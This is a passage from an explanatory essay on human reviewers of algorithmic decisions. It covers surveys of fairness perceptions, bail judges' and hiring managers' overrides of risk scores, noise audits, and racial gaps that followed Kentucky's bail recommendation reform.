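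This might also reconcile the token experiment with the 2020 experiment. In 2020, a free decider let participants avoid one stranger's rule, whereas in the token experiment, choosing the algorithm let them avoid one stranger's opinion. This is a guess, and one finding counts slightly against it: participants who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm. Unlike the 2020 experiment, the token experiment also made everyone choose, at no cost, so its majority may include many people with hardly any preference.

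The stakes also differed. The two experiments used very small amounts of real money (participants in the token experiment earned about nine euros on average). The surveys asked about prison and mortgages, but the answers didn't affect any respondent's own sentence or mortgage.

Bosri and colleagues found no sign that people with more to fear from prejudice avoid human deciders, a possibility raised in the previous section. The 43% of participants who said they belonged to a minority group rated human decisions about as highly as everyone else did. In the prison scenario they found automation less acceptable than others did, but this difference only just reached statistical significance and was one of many comparisons, so it could be due to chance. Participants worried that employees might discriminate by race, gender or appearance, or favour applicants with backgrounds like their own. Despite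 these worries, many apparently still preferred a human.

People often prefer humans to make serious decisions about individuals, and their reasons often amount to wanting discretion. But the surveys compared humans with machines, so they cannot separate a preference for discretion from the other things people like about humans.

### Wanting a human to check the machine

In all these studies the choice was between a human and a machine. A loan applicant in a reviewed system gets both, because the algorithm assesses the application and then a reviewer looks at the result. A person could reasonably prefer an algorithm to a human for the first decision and still want a human to check it.

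Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested reviewers directly. They asked 1,598 people in the United States to rate the fairness of decisions about where to send police patrols, whom to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about one of four procedures:

- A human analyses the case and decides.
- An algorithm analyses the case, and a human always does a separate analysis before deciding.
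- An algorithm analyses the case, and the decision usually rests on its analysis alone. A human has the final say but only sometimes does a separate analysis.
- An algorithm analyses the case and decides, and no human can override it.

The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair).

| Procedure | All | Policing | School | Refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
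| Algorithm, human always analyses | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Algorithm, human sometimes analyses | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

The policing results show why asking who should decide first is different from asking whether people want a check on the decision. Participants thought a police officer alone was no fairer than an algorithm alone, but they rated an officer who worked through the case with an algorithm's help half a point higher than either. A survey that offered only the officer or the algorithm would not have shown this.

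The two procedures that combined a human with an algorithm gave the human the same discretion to reverse any result. They differed only in how often the human examined the case, which made a difference of 0.36 points. Adding a human who could override the algorithm but seldom examined the case raised the score by only 0.20 points over having no human. People seem to value a reviewer's attention to the case at least as much as the reviewer's power to change the result.

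The differences are small for a seven-point scale, and all four procedures scored above the midpoint. The participants also read only short descriptions of procedures that would not affect them. But the study is still evidence that people prefer review, provided that the reviewer does some work.

Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked what people want from the person who intervenes. They interviewed 21 people who let their homes to holidaymakers about a system Amsterdam had designed to find illegal rentals. Eight interviewees expected civil servants to correct the system's errors. One pointed out that databases go out of date, so a licence on file might be an old one. Six said that an algorithm could not take account of context or let an owner argue back. Others wanted the civil servant to be polite, or to show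 care and understand their fears.

Little of this requires a reviewer who may set the rule aside. Correcting an outdated licence record, for instance, means applying the rule properly. Nearly all the interviewees also wanted a decision to rest on relevant facts and to identify the rule the owner had broken. They seem to have wanted a clear rule and a competent person who would listen, which is a narrower wish than discretion.

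Yurrita and colleagues then gave 223 people a scenario in which either an algorithm alone sent owners a warning letter, or a civil servant decided whether to send one after considering the algorithm's output. People rated the civil servant with the algorithm as more able and more benevolent than the algorithm alone. Higher ratings for ability and integrity went with higher ratings for fairness. The civil servant was the same unnamed official throughout, so the experiment does not show whether a better trained or kinder one would have been rated higher.

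Yurrita and colleagues review two earlier experiments that found no significant difference in perceived fairness between full automation and automation with a human supervisor. Those supervisors oversaw an algorithm's decisions, whereas the Amsterdam civil servant made the decision. This fits the pattern in Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's results. The preference extends to reviewers who consider the case themselves, but there is much less evidence that it extends to reviewers who are merely able to step in.

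### Acceptance, legitimacy and good outcomes

If people want active reviewers with the power to override, whether that is a reason to provide them depends on what the reviewers are for. Reviewers might make people more willing to accept the system, make the organisation's use of it more legitimate, or improve decisions, and a design can achieve one of these aims but fail at another.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach argue that public preferences matter for two reasons. Democratic governments should respond to citizens' views about how officials make decisions, and earlier research suggests that people who think a procedure is fair are more likely to see the authority behind it as legitimate and to obey it. These are good reasons for a public agency to care what people think, especially because people can't switch to a competing agency.

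But people rated the procedure in which a human only sometimes analysed the case about as legitimate as the one in which a human did everything. An agency that cared only about acceptance could therefore use a reviewer who approves the algorithm's decisions with little scrutiny. Regulators in Europe reject that kind of review, for reasons that don't depend on how people rate it.

People also express preferences that no designer should simply follow. Bosri and colleagues asked participants to trade accuracy against equal treatment. In the prison scenario, 80% chose one of the two options that put accuracy first, and 45% chose a system that strongly favoured one group and was otherwise correct. The survey's example of favouritism was a system that favoured brunettes, and people might well answer differently about race. Even so, a court could not defend adopting a biased tool by citing a survey.

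The best-known early work on letting people alter an algorithm's output was about acceptance rather than better decisions. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported in 2015 that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In 2018 they reported that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, measured both willingness and accuracy. They asked 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, to predict how American high school students had scored on a maths test from a short profile of each student. Participants could get an estimate from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. Some had to submit the estimate as it stood, while others could change it.

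Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they could not change the estimate, and about 73% when they could. They were also more confident in their predictions when they could make changes. But those predictions were slightly worse, missing the true score by an average of 18.0 percentiles instead of 17.4. Reviewers are supposed to catch large errors, but participants changed the worst estimates a little less often than the others (60% against 64%), and by smaller amounts.

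Whether greater uptake is worth the lost accuracy depends on what people would do without the algorithm. If anyone who rejects the model works alone and misses by *h* percentiles on average, the experiment's figures give an average error of 0.66 × 17.4 + 0.34*h* when nobody can change the model's estimates, and 0.73 × 18.0 + 0.27*h* when they can. The second figure is lower only if *h* is above about 23.7. Letting people change the estimates would therefore improve the predictions overall only if people working alone were much less accurate than the model. In the experiment itself, the alternative was a human estimate of equal quality, so higher uptake brought no benefit.

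This result does not show that reviewers generally make decisions worse, because the participants were not experts, received no feedback, and had no information beyond the profiles the model used. A loan officer who can telephone an applicant is in a better position. The participants were also users of the model, and the high school students whose scores they predicted had no say. A finding about uptake therefore applies more naturally to the loan officer than to the applicant, who usually cannot refuse the bank's software. However, the machine can influence a reviewer's judgement. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that incorrect advice from a supposed AI system affected people's judgements of defendants.

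Poor outcomes also make the preference a weaker reason for giving reviewers discretion. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought that a human who always analysed the case alongside an algorithm would be more accurate than either alone, and this belief accounted for much of that procedure's higher fairness rating. Where the belief is false, people may be asking for review because they expect it to improve accuracy, and learning that it doesn't might change their minds. But the participants' dislike of an algorithm deciding alone was largely independent of how accurate they thought it was, so that part of the preference might remain.

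People's preference for reviewers with discretion is a reason to provide them, but a weak one where review makes decisions less accurate or less equal. It is a stronger reason when people know how the reviewers perform and still want them.

### Individual justice

Another argument for discretion is based on individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should assess each case on its own merits instead of generalising from earlier cases. The computer scientist Reuben Binns connects this idea with human review in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022). The argument does not depend on whether people prefer discretion.

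Suppose a lender's software gives an applicant an 18% chance of default, and the figure is exactly right for people with the same recorded details. Of 100 such people, 82 would repay. If the bank refuses them all, it turns away 82 reliable borrowers because of what others like them have done. Each could complain that the bank never considered them as an individual. No list of details fixed in advance can include everything that might matter, so somebody must be able to look at the case and depart from the recommendation. One person surveyed by Bosri and colleagues made the same point about prisoners: "People can change, and patterns can be broken".

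This argument would hold even if every survey found that people preferred algorithms. It also explains why the reviewer's attention matters, because a reviewer who overrides a recommendation without studying the case has not given the applicant individual justice.

The argument from individual justice is weaker when a decision rests on a prediction, because reviewers generalise too. A loan officer who approves someone with a new job is relying on the belief that people with steady wages usually repay. That belief comes from earlier cases, as the software's estimate does, and probably from fewer of them. The argument is stronger when the decision depends on what a person did or deserves. If a warehouse's software recommends dismissing a worker for slow output, and the worker was slow because a conveyor had broken, a supervisor who learns this does not need statistics about other workers to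 see that the dismissal would be unfair.

The classic reply is that justice also requires treating like cases alike. If the same broken conveyor slowed two workers, and only one has a sympathetic supervisor, the other has a legitimate complaint. Fixed rules protect people against such unequal treatment, and discretion removes some of that protection.

Consistency and attention to individual circumstances are compatible in principle. Cases are alike when they share all the facts that matter, including facts the software never recorded. A supervisor who spares a worker because the conveyor caused the delay is treating that worker differently from people who were slow for no good reason, as consistency requires. But the supervisor must then spare everyone else the conveyor delayed, so the exception becomes a rule, even though nobody wrote it down beforehand.

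This commitment is hard to keep. Reviewers see different files, and some people explain themselves better than others. One worker may mention the conveyor while another is too nervous to speak or doesn't know it matters. If the supervisor spares only the first, the decision may be right for that worker and still treat like cases differently.

Individual justice therefore supports a limited kind of discretion. It gives reviewers a reason to depart from a recommendation when they find a relevant fact, but it also obliges them to look for the same fact in other people's cases. It does not justify departing on grounds they would not apply to the next person.

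## Whether overrides add information or inconsistency

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl described a case in which anybody would override a formula. The formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then the family doctor reports that the professor has just broken a leg. The formula doesn't account for broken legs, so a sensible forecaster will override it and predict that the professor will stay at home.

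The broken leg is the best kind of private information because it is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Reviewers more often learn facts of uncertain value. A loan officer may notice that an applicant arrived late or spoke confidently, and must guess what, if anything, this implies about repayment.

Broken-leg cases, in which a reviewer knows a decisive fact that the algorithm doesn't take into account, justify a general power to override only if such facts are common enough to matter and reviewers can tell them from irrelevant ones. The rarer the decisive facts are, the better reviewers must be at ignoring irrelevant ones.

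Suppose a formula predicts that each of 1,000 professors will go to the cinema, and 10 of them have broken a leg. The formula is wrong about those 10 and right about 90% of the other 990. A reviewer who finds every broken leg corrects 10 errors, but may also override other predictions for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant. Of every 10 such overrides, nine replace a right prediction with a wrong one and one does the reverse, a net loss of eight. After 13 needless overrides, the reviewer has added more errors than they have removed. If 100 of the professors had broken a leg, it would take about 125 needless overrides to cancel the gains.

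### Comparing a judge with an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025, *Review of Economic Studies*) examines whether bail judges' overrides add valuable private information or bring back human mistakes. A 2023 version, which gives the method in full, describes 37,855 cases that 62 judges heard in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between October 2016 and March 2020.

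The law there requires judges to release most defendants while minimising pretrial misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime before the case ends. Judges may consider a fact about the defendant only if it bears on the risk of misconduct. For each case they receive a report with two risk scores, one for each kind of misconduct, and a recommendation. The algorithm recommends detention for defendants in the highest band of the new-crime score, about 16% of the total.

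The report also contains facts that the algorithm does not use, such as the defendant's race and address, details of the charge, and any warnings from a pretrial services officer. Judges usually decide from this report before the hearing, which tends to last less than five minutes. Most of what they know beyond the algorithm's inputs is therefore in the report.

The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, or 18% overall. Like the loan officer in the earlier example, a judge may object to the cutoff or may disagree with the algorithm about which defendants are riskier. Only the second kind of disagreement tests whether the judge knows something useful.

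Angelova and colleagues separate a judge's leniency from how the judge ranks defendants by comparing each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they ask what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who is more lenient than the algorithm but ranks defendants the same way would release the same people, so any difference in outcomes must come from the ranking.

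For judge *j*, the measure is

Δ*ⱼ* = *Mⱼ* − *A*(*Rⱼ*)

where *Rⱼ* is the share of defendants the judge releases, *Mⱼ* is the misconduct rate among those defendants, and *A*(*Rⱼ*) is the misconduct rate among the defendants the algorithm would release at the same rate. A positive Δ means that the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 defendants. The algorithm would also release 800, but the two lists differ.

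| Defendants | Number | Misconduct if released |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm both release | 700 | 90 |
| Only the judge releases | 100 | 38 |
| Only the algorithm releases | 100 | 22 |
| Neither releases | 100 | not needed |

The judge's misconduct rate is (90 + 38) / 800, or 16%. The algorithm's is (90 + 22) / 800, or 14%, so Δ is 2 percentage points. The denominator is the 800 people released, not all 1,000 defendants, because people in jail can't miss court and mostly can't commit new crimes. Dividing by 1,000 would shrink the difference to 1.6 points.

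### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

Nobody can observe the 22 in the third row of the table, because the judge kept those 100 people in jail. If the judge had good reasons to detain them, counting only the low-scoring defendants who were released would make the algorithm look better than it was. Without assumptions about how detained defendants would have behaved, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

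Angelova and colleagues filled the gap by using the court's rota. A defendant's judge depended largely on who was on shift, so assignment was close to random among people arrested at about the same time and place. They checked this and found that stricter and more lenient judges saw similar defendants.

When cases are assigned to judges nearly at random, the defendants with scores below a given cutoff should be about equally risky from one judge to the next. If one judge released all of their defendants below the cutoff, the misconduct rate among them would therefore be roughly the rate for the whole group, including people like those whom stricter judges detained.

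Some judges released nearly everyone below a given cutoff, but few released everyone. Angelova and colleagues therefore plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the judge's release rate for that group, fitted a straight line, and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. The estimated rate was 13.8% for defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

They repeated the procedure at nine cutoffs. If the algorithm released only the lowest-scoring 69% of defendants, the estimated rate was 11.5%, and it rose gradually to 14.7% as the algorithm released more people. They joined these points to get a value of *A* for every judge's release rate.

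### What the overrides did

At the same release rates, the misconduct rate among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than under the algorithm's. That difference is 15% of the average misconduct rate of 15.9%. Angelova and colleagues estimate that letting the algorithm decide would prevent about 300 offences a year in the city without releasing fewer people.

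They also estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. This describes the combined effect of each judge's overrides, so a judge who did worse overall may still have made many good ones. Before correction, 76% of judges were above the algorithm's rate. Some judges heard few cases and could look good by luck, and correcting for this raises the estimate to 90%. A second correction method gave 92%.

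Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than a lottery that released the same number of people. Because a lottery selects people regardless of risk, its misconduct rate would be the average for all defendants, 14.7%, whatever share it released. Most judges had a higher estimated rate.

The defendants whom judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, and Angelova and colleagues observe that the city could have achieved a lower rate by releasing everybody. But more defendants would then have committed misconduct. Of every 1,000 defendants, the judges released about 830, of whom about 132 missed court or were arrested again. If the judges had released all 1,000, about 147 would have done so, but about 170 fewer people would have been in jail.

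Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half, and found that judges who did badly in the first half tended to do badly in the second. The correlation between the two halves was 0.64 after correcting for noise, so the differences between judges were not just luck.

### What the better judges did differently

The data were too noisy to identify the best 10% of judges individually. Angelova and colleagues instead labeled 43 judges "low-skill" because they were at least 90% confident that these judges had done worse than the algorithm, and labeled the other 19 "high-skill." The high-skill group is about three times as large as the headline 10%, so it probably includes some judges who did slightly worse than the algorithm. On average, its misconduct rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than the algorithm's, while the low-skill group's was 3.5 points higher.

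The two groups overrode recommendations about equally often and in the same ranges of the risk score. They also gave similar weight to the facts the algorithm used, such as prior arrests. A supervisor looking at override counts would have had trouble telling them apart.

To see what else influenced the judges, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict each group's decisions from the facts the algorithm used. Its predictions reflected the judges' usual habits but left out anything else they had considered. High-skill judges had a misconduct rate about 1.7 percentage points lower than the model's predicted decisions would have produced, while low-skill judges had a rate about 2.8 points higher. Whatever else the low-skill judges considered was therefore making their decisions worse.

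Some of those things were in the reports. Low-skill judges were much more reluctant than high-skill judges to release people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was a weak predictor of misconduct. They were less wary of people charged with violence against an adult, a charge that did predict misconduct.

The low-skill judges also reacted to other defendants' cases. Angelova and colleagues studied how judges ruled after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release. Usually a different judge had released that person, and the case was unrelated to the defendants who came next. Over the following four shifts, low-skill judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while high-skill judges' rate barely changed. The difference between the groups was borderline statistically significant. For all judges together, the release rate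 fell by 5.4 points and returned to normal by the fourth shift.

The fall was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. Misconduct among those released did not measurably decrease. A defendant's chance of release thus depended on what the judge happened to hear a day or two earlier. This inconsistency harmed almost entirely non-white defendants, so in this court its effects were hard to distinguish from those of prejudice.

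Angelova and colleagues asked the judges what they considered in deciding whether to set money bail. High-skill judges were less likely to report giving high weight to race, and more likely to mention mental health, drug use and the defendant's finances. This evidence is suggestive at most, because only 28 judges answered and the groups' recorded decisions did not differ significantly in how they treated white and non-white defendants.

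Judges' years of experience, gender, political party and law degrees had no clear connection with skill, but past work in law enforcement did. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group, and their misconduct rates compared with the algorithm were about 2.5 points worse than other judges'. Angelova and colleagues suggest that police work may train people to decide quickly without considering alternatives. Because this was the only positive result among several traits tested, a court would be unwise to choose judges on this basis.

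High-skill judges also attached different conditions to release. They were about 13 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to require supervision and 9 points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment, but 10 points less likely to set money bail. Supervision or treatment may itself prevent misconduct, so a judge with a low misconduct rate may have predicted well whom to release or may have set conditions that helped people avoid misconduct. Either would be a good use of discretion, but only the first involves private information about risk.

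### Accuracy and racial fairness

Angelova and colleagues report that the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm did so in both accuracy and fairness. They measure fairness by the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who are equally likely to commit misconduct. About two-thirds of the judges had a larger gap than the algorithm, and a third had a smaller one.

In a 2022 version of the paper, Angelova and colleagues report that low-skill judges widened the racial gap and high-skill judges narrowed it, though without closing it. This counts against the idea that judges sacrifice accuracy for equal treatment. However, the link between accuracy and fairness appears only when the judges are sorted into two groups. Angelova and colleagues found no link when they used each judge's exact Δ in the 2023 version. The safer conclusion is that accurate judges were no less fair than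 others. Differences between judges in how they follow recommendations can also widen racial gaps, as the economist Alex Albright found in Kentucky.

### How well the findings survive other assumptions

Angelova and colleagues repeated the analysis using other methods and definitions of misconduct, and for particular groups of defendants. The table shows some of the results.

| Version of the analysis | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than a lottery |
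|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 90% | 69% |
| Curve instead of a straight line | 98% | 92% |
| No adjustment for shift and time | 97% | 41% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| White defendants only | 92% | 86% |
| Non-white defendants only | 80% | 44% |
| Defendants charged with felonies only | 78% | 14% |

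The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm is robust. It also holds in an analysis that extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and then assumes the best or the worst about everyone else, which puts the share of judges who did worse at 87% to 90%. The city's algorithm was a simple points system, and a more sophisticated one would have outperformed about 95% of the judges.

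The claim that most judges could have done better by tossing a coin has attracted attention, but it is the weakest of the main findings. Estimates of the share of judges who did worse than a lottery range from 14% to 92%. The result depends heavily on the estimated misconduct rate for all defendants, which is 14.7% with a standard error of one percentage point. The rate for released defendants, 15.9%, is only slightly more than one standard error higher. Taken literally, the two rates also imply that detained defendants would have had a misconduct rate of about 9%, which would mean that the judges as a group detained the safer people. That is possible but would be surprising, because the judges detained high-scoring defendants more often.

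### Judges with other aims

A judge may release someone for reasons unrelated to the risk of misconduct. Suppose two defendants pose the same risk, but one is a single parent who would lose a job if jailed. A humane judge might release the parent even if the parent's risk were somewhat higher. Over many cases, the defendants this judge released would have a higher misconduct rate than those the algorithm would release at the same release rate. Under Δ, the difference would be treated as error, even though it came from the judge's choice to spare people who had more to lose.

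The first answer is that the law bars bail judges in this city from pursuing such aims, so a positive Δ means that they are doing worse at their legal task. But this doesn't show that they predict poorly, and many people would think better of the humane judge than of the law.

Angelova and colleagues looked for signs that judges who did worse than the algorithm were pursuing other aims. To allow for judges who care more about violence than about missed court dates, the researchers counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of misconduct by its social cost, and the results were similar. They also compared judges with the algorithm within subgroups, because a judge who favoured the young, for example, but otherwise ranked defendants as well as the algorithm would match it within each age group. In every subgroup they examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge,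 at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

These checks cover only traits that the researchers could record and chose to test. A judge who favours parents with steady jobs could still look unskilled in all of them. Such unmeasured preferences are a weaker explanation for judges' reactions to unrelated violent cases, because a judge's concern for defendants' families has no reason to weaken for three shifts after such a case and then return.

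The objection is stronger outside bail decisions. A judge passing sentence may lawfully consider punishment and rehabilitation as well as the risk of reoffending, so leniency to the young can be a legitimate aim rather than a mistake. Comparing sentencing overrides with a risk score therefore assesses only part of the judge's task.

### Managers who overrode a hiring test

Researchers have found a similar pattern in hiring, where the employer's main aim is often simpler. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that recruited for low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or call centre jobs. The firms had adopted an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red, from most to least promising. Hiring managers saw the ratings alongside interviews and CVs, and could hire whom they liked.

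The main measure of success was how long new employees stayed. This mattered because half of those who left did so within 99 days, after their firm had paid for several weeks of training. Firms introduced the test at different sites at different times, and people hired with it stayed about 25% longer than people hired without it.

Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant while a higher-rated one went without a job. They then divided by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made with the same applicants and the same number of vacancies:

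exception rate = [*Y* × *g* + *R* × (*g* + *y*)] / maximum possible

Here *Y* and *R* are the numbers of yellow and red applicants hired, and *g* and *y* are the numbers of green and yellow applicants not hired. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and a yellow. The manager has passed over three greens for one yellow, which counts as 1 × 3 = 3 exceptions. The worst possible choice, both reds and one yellow, would produce 2 × (5 + 2) + 1 × 5 = 19 exceptions. The exception rate is 3/19, or 16%. The average across the firms was 22%.

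This measure, like the comparison at equal release rates, keeps the number of people selected fixed. A manager cannot raise the exception rate just by hiring more people, so the rate reflects disagreement about who is best.

Hoffman and colleagues found that managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher hired people who stayed 6% to 7% less time. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test did not, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. The study compared managers at the same site, and its strictest comparison also controlled for the number and ratings of their applicants. The test also brought smaller benefits at sites where managers made more exceptions.

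To check whether these managers simply had weak green applicants, Hoffman and colleagues looked at people whom a manager had first passed over and then hired in a later month. Once hired, greens passed over in favour of a red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer. Greens passed over in favour of a yellow stayed about 4% longer, a difference that could be due to chance. This method has the advantage of using actual outcomes for people who were first passed over, whereas the bail researchers had to estimate the equivalent outcomes. But it covers only applicants who were still willing to take the job, and whom the firm still wanted, a month or more later.

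Managers might also have accepted shorter job tenures in return for faster workers. At the six firms that recorded output per hour, managers who made more exceptions showed no sign of hiring more productive people.

A more serious weakness is that the data did not include job offers. If every green applicant turned down the job and the manager then hired a yellow applicant, the records would show an exception that the manager never chose to make. The results were similar among groups of applicants with at least as many greens as vacancies, where this is less likely to have happened. Managers were also not randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways.

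Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overrule the test because they are "biased or mistaken". The researchers use "bias" to mean any preference that does not serve the firm, such as liking applicants who share one's hobbies. They did not test whether exceptions disadvantaged women or ethnic minorities, so the study is evidence of poor judgement but not of prejudice in the sense used here.

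The managers were at a disadvantage as reviewers because they generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little opportunity to learn from their mistakes. The jobs were also routine and involved no teamwork, and an interview may reveal more that matters when the work is complex. The results compare managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so they do not show that a ban on exceptions would have been best. Some of the rarer exceptions may have been true broken-leg cases.

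Research on doctors, reviewed by Angelova and colleagues, is more mixed, and some of it concerns written guidelines rather than algorithms. Jason Abaluck and colleagues found that differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines on atrial fibrillation, a heart condition. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other people, perhaps because they know more. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found that giving radiologists an algorithm's predictions made their decisions more accurate on average only if they also had contextual information. Expertise may also help when the algorithm is faulty. Staff at one child maltreatment hotline were more likely to override scores that the system had miscalculated.

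### Giving several reviewers the same file

The bail and hiring studies infer inconsistency from outcomes, which takes years of data and some strong assumptions. An organisation can measure it directly by giving the same files to several reviewers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein call this a noise audit.

A lender could take 50 old applications and have 10 loan officers decide each one independently, with the algorithm's recommendation on the screen as usual. All the officers see the same facts, so private information cannot explain any disagreement. For each file, the lender then works out how often two officers would disagree. If *k* of *n* officers approve the application, the share of pairs that disagree is

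*k*(*n* − *k*) / [*n*(*n* − 1) / 2]

When nine of ten officers approve a file and one refuses it, 9 of the 45 possible pairs of officers disagree, or 20%. When the officers split five to five, 25 pairs disagree, or 56%. Averaging these percentages across the files gives the chance that an applicant's result would change if a different officer reviewed the file.

Approval rates alone can hide inconsistency between officers. Two officers who each approve 60 of 100 files might agree about every applicant, or they might disagree about as many as 80. If they disagree about 80, the outcome for those applicants depends on which officer reviews the file.

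The same method can show why officers disagree. If some officers approve more files than others but all rank the applicants alike, they differ only in strictness, and clearer guidance on the cutoff may be enough. If they rank the applicants differently, they weigh the facts differently. Giving an officer the same file again some weeks later, with the name and other surface details changed, shows whether that officer is consistent over time. The lender could also show half the officers a shocking case of fraud just before the file, to see whether they react as the low-skill judges did.

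The lender can test whether the recommendation makes officers more consistent by showing it on a random half of the files and hiding it on the rest as a baseline. The algorithm alone would score perfectly on consistency, since a fixed program always gives the same answer to the same file.

Officers who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual, so the best design mixes the old files into their ordinary work. Even then, the test leaves out whatever officers learn by telephoning an applicant, which may be their best information. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy, because officers who accept every recommendation without reading the file will agree perfectly. To catch them, the lender can include some files whose recommendations it already knows were wrong.

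## Unequal overrides in courts

Judges override unequally when they follow a recommendation more often for one group of defendants than for another with the same scores. Suppose a tool recommends release without money bail for anyone below a certain score, and 1,000 white and 1,000 Black defendants score below it. Before the court adopted the tool's recommendations, judges released 300 defendants in each group without money bail and required money bail from the other 700. Afterwards, they released 175 more white defendants without money bail, but only 91 more Black defendants. The share released without money bail rose from 30% in both groups to 47.5% of white defendants and 39.1% of Black defendants, a gap of 8.4 percentage points.

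More generally, suppose judges with no recommendation would release a share *r* of each group without money bail. The recommendation then changes their decision for a share *f* of the remaining defendants in one group and a share *g* in the other. The gap between the groups is

(*f* − *g*) × (1 − *r*)

In the example, *f* is 25%, *g* is 13% and *r* is 30%, which gives 12% × 70%, or 8.4%.

The Black defendants are better off than before, but they have gained only about half as much as the white defendants. Judges treated the two groups equally without the recommendation, and would also do so if they never overrode it. Overrides can therefore create a new disparity as well as restore an old one.

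### The Kentucky bail reform

A similar gap appeared in Kentucky after June 2011. Judges there usually decide on bail by telephone. A court employee describes the arrest and the defendant, who is not on the line, and the judge decides within a few minutes whether the defendant must pay to leave jail. In *Who decides?*, McKay (2025) describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

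At the time of the reform, court employees scored each defendant on 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal record. A total of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. Judges heard only the risk level. On 8 June 2011, a new state law began recommending release without money bail ("lenient bail") for defendants at low or moderate risk, with no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a brief reason, such as "flight risk".

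The legislature set the cut-off so that lenient bail was recommended in 90% of cases, although judges had been granting it in only 32%. The scoring method stayed the same, so Alex Albright could separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) made two comparisons using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013.

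One test compared defendants at different risk levels over time. If something else had made judges more lenient in June 2011, high-risk defendants should have benefited too, but their rate of lenient bail hardly changed. For low- and moderate-risk defendants, the rate rose by about 15 percentage points from 31%. Judges still overrode the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

The other comparison was between defendants just below and just above the cut-off, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation and a score of 14 did not. After the reform, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off. Some of that gap had other causes, because defendants just below the cut-off also had fewer past felony convictions and a "moderate" label instead of a "high" one. Those differences existed before the reform too, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting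 that earlier gap leaves 6.2 percentage points due to the recommendation.

This figure needs a correction, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how many already did so from the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. The gap there was 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 after it, which suggests that judges had been using the levels in about 80% of cases. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the label for the first time. If *L* is the effect of a "moderate" label compared with a "high" one, the effect of the recommendation is

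6.2 − 0.2 × *L*

The earlier gap of 6.5 percentage points limits *L* to between 0 and 8.1, so the recommendation accounts for 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points. Because 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, this is a relative increase of 30% to 40%.

Albright also looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had a score of zero. Judges hardly need a label to see that these people are low risk, but the share given lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This supports the view that the recommendation mattered for reasons other than the information it conveyed.

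### The gap between Black and white defendants

An earlier draft of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) reports results by race. Before the reform, about 31% of white defendants and 30% of Black defendants received lenient bail. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 for Black defendants. Before June 2011, white and Black defendants with the same score received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants were consistently treated more leniently at scores where the recommendation applied, but there was no consistent gap above the cut-off, where it did not apply.

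Part of the racial gap in lenient bail came from the scores. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, so the recommendation covered a smaller share of Black defendants. If judges had always followed it, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to receive lenient bail, but in practice they were 9.3 percentage points less likely.

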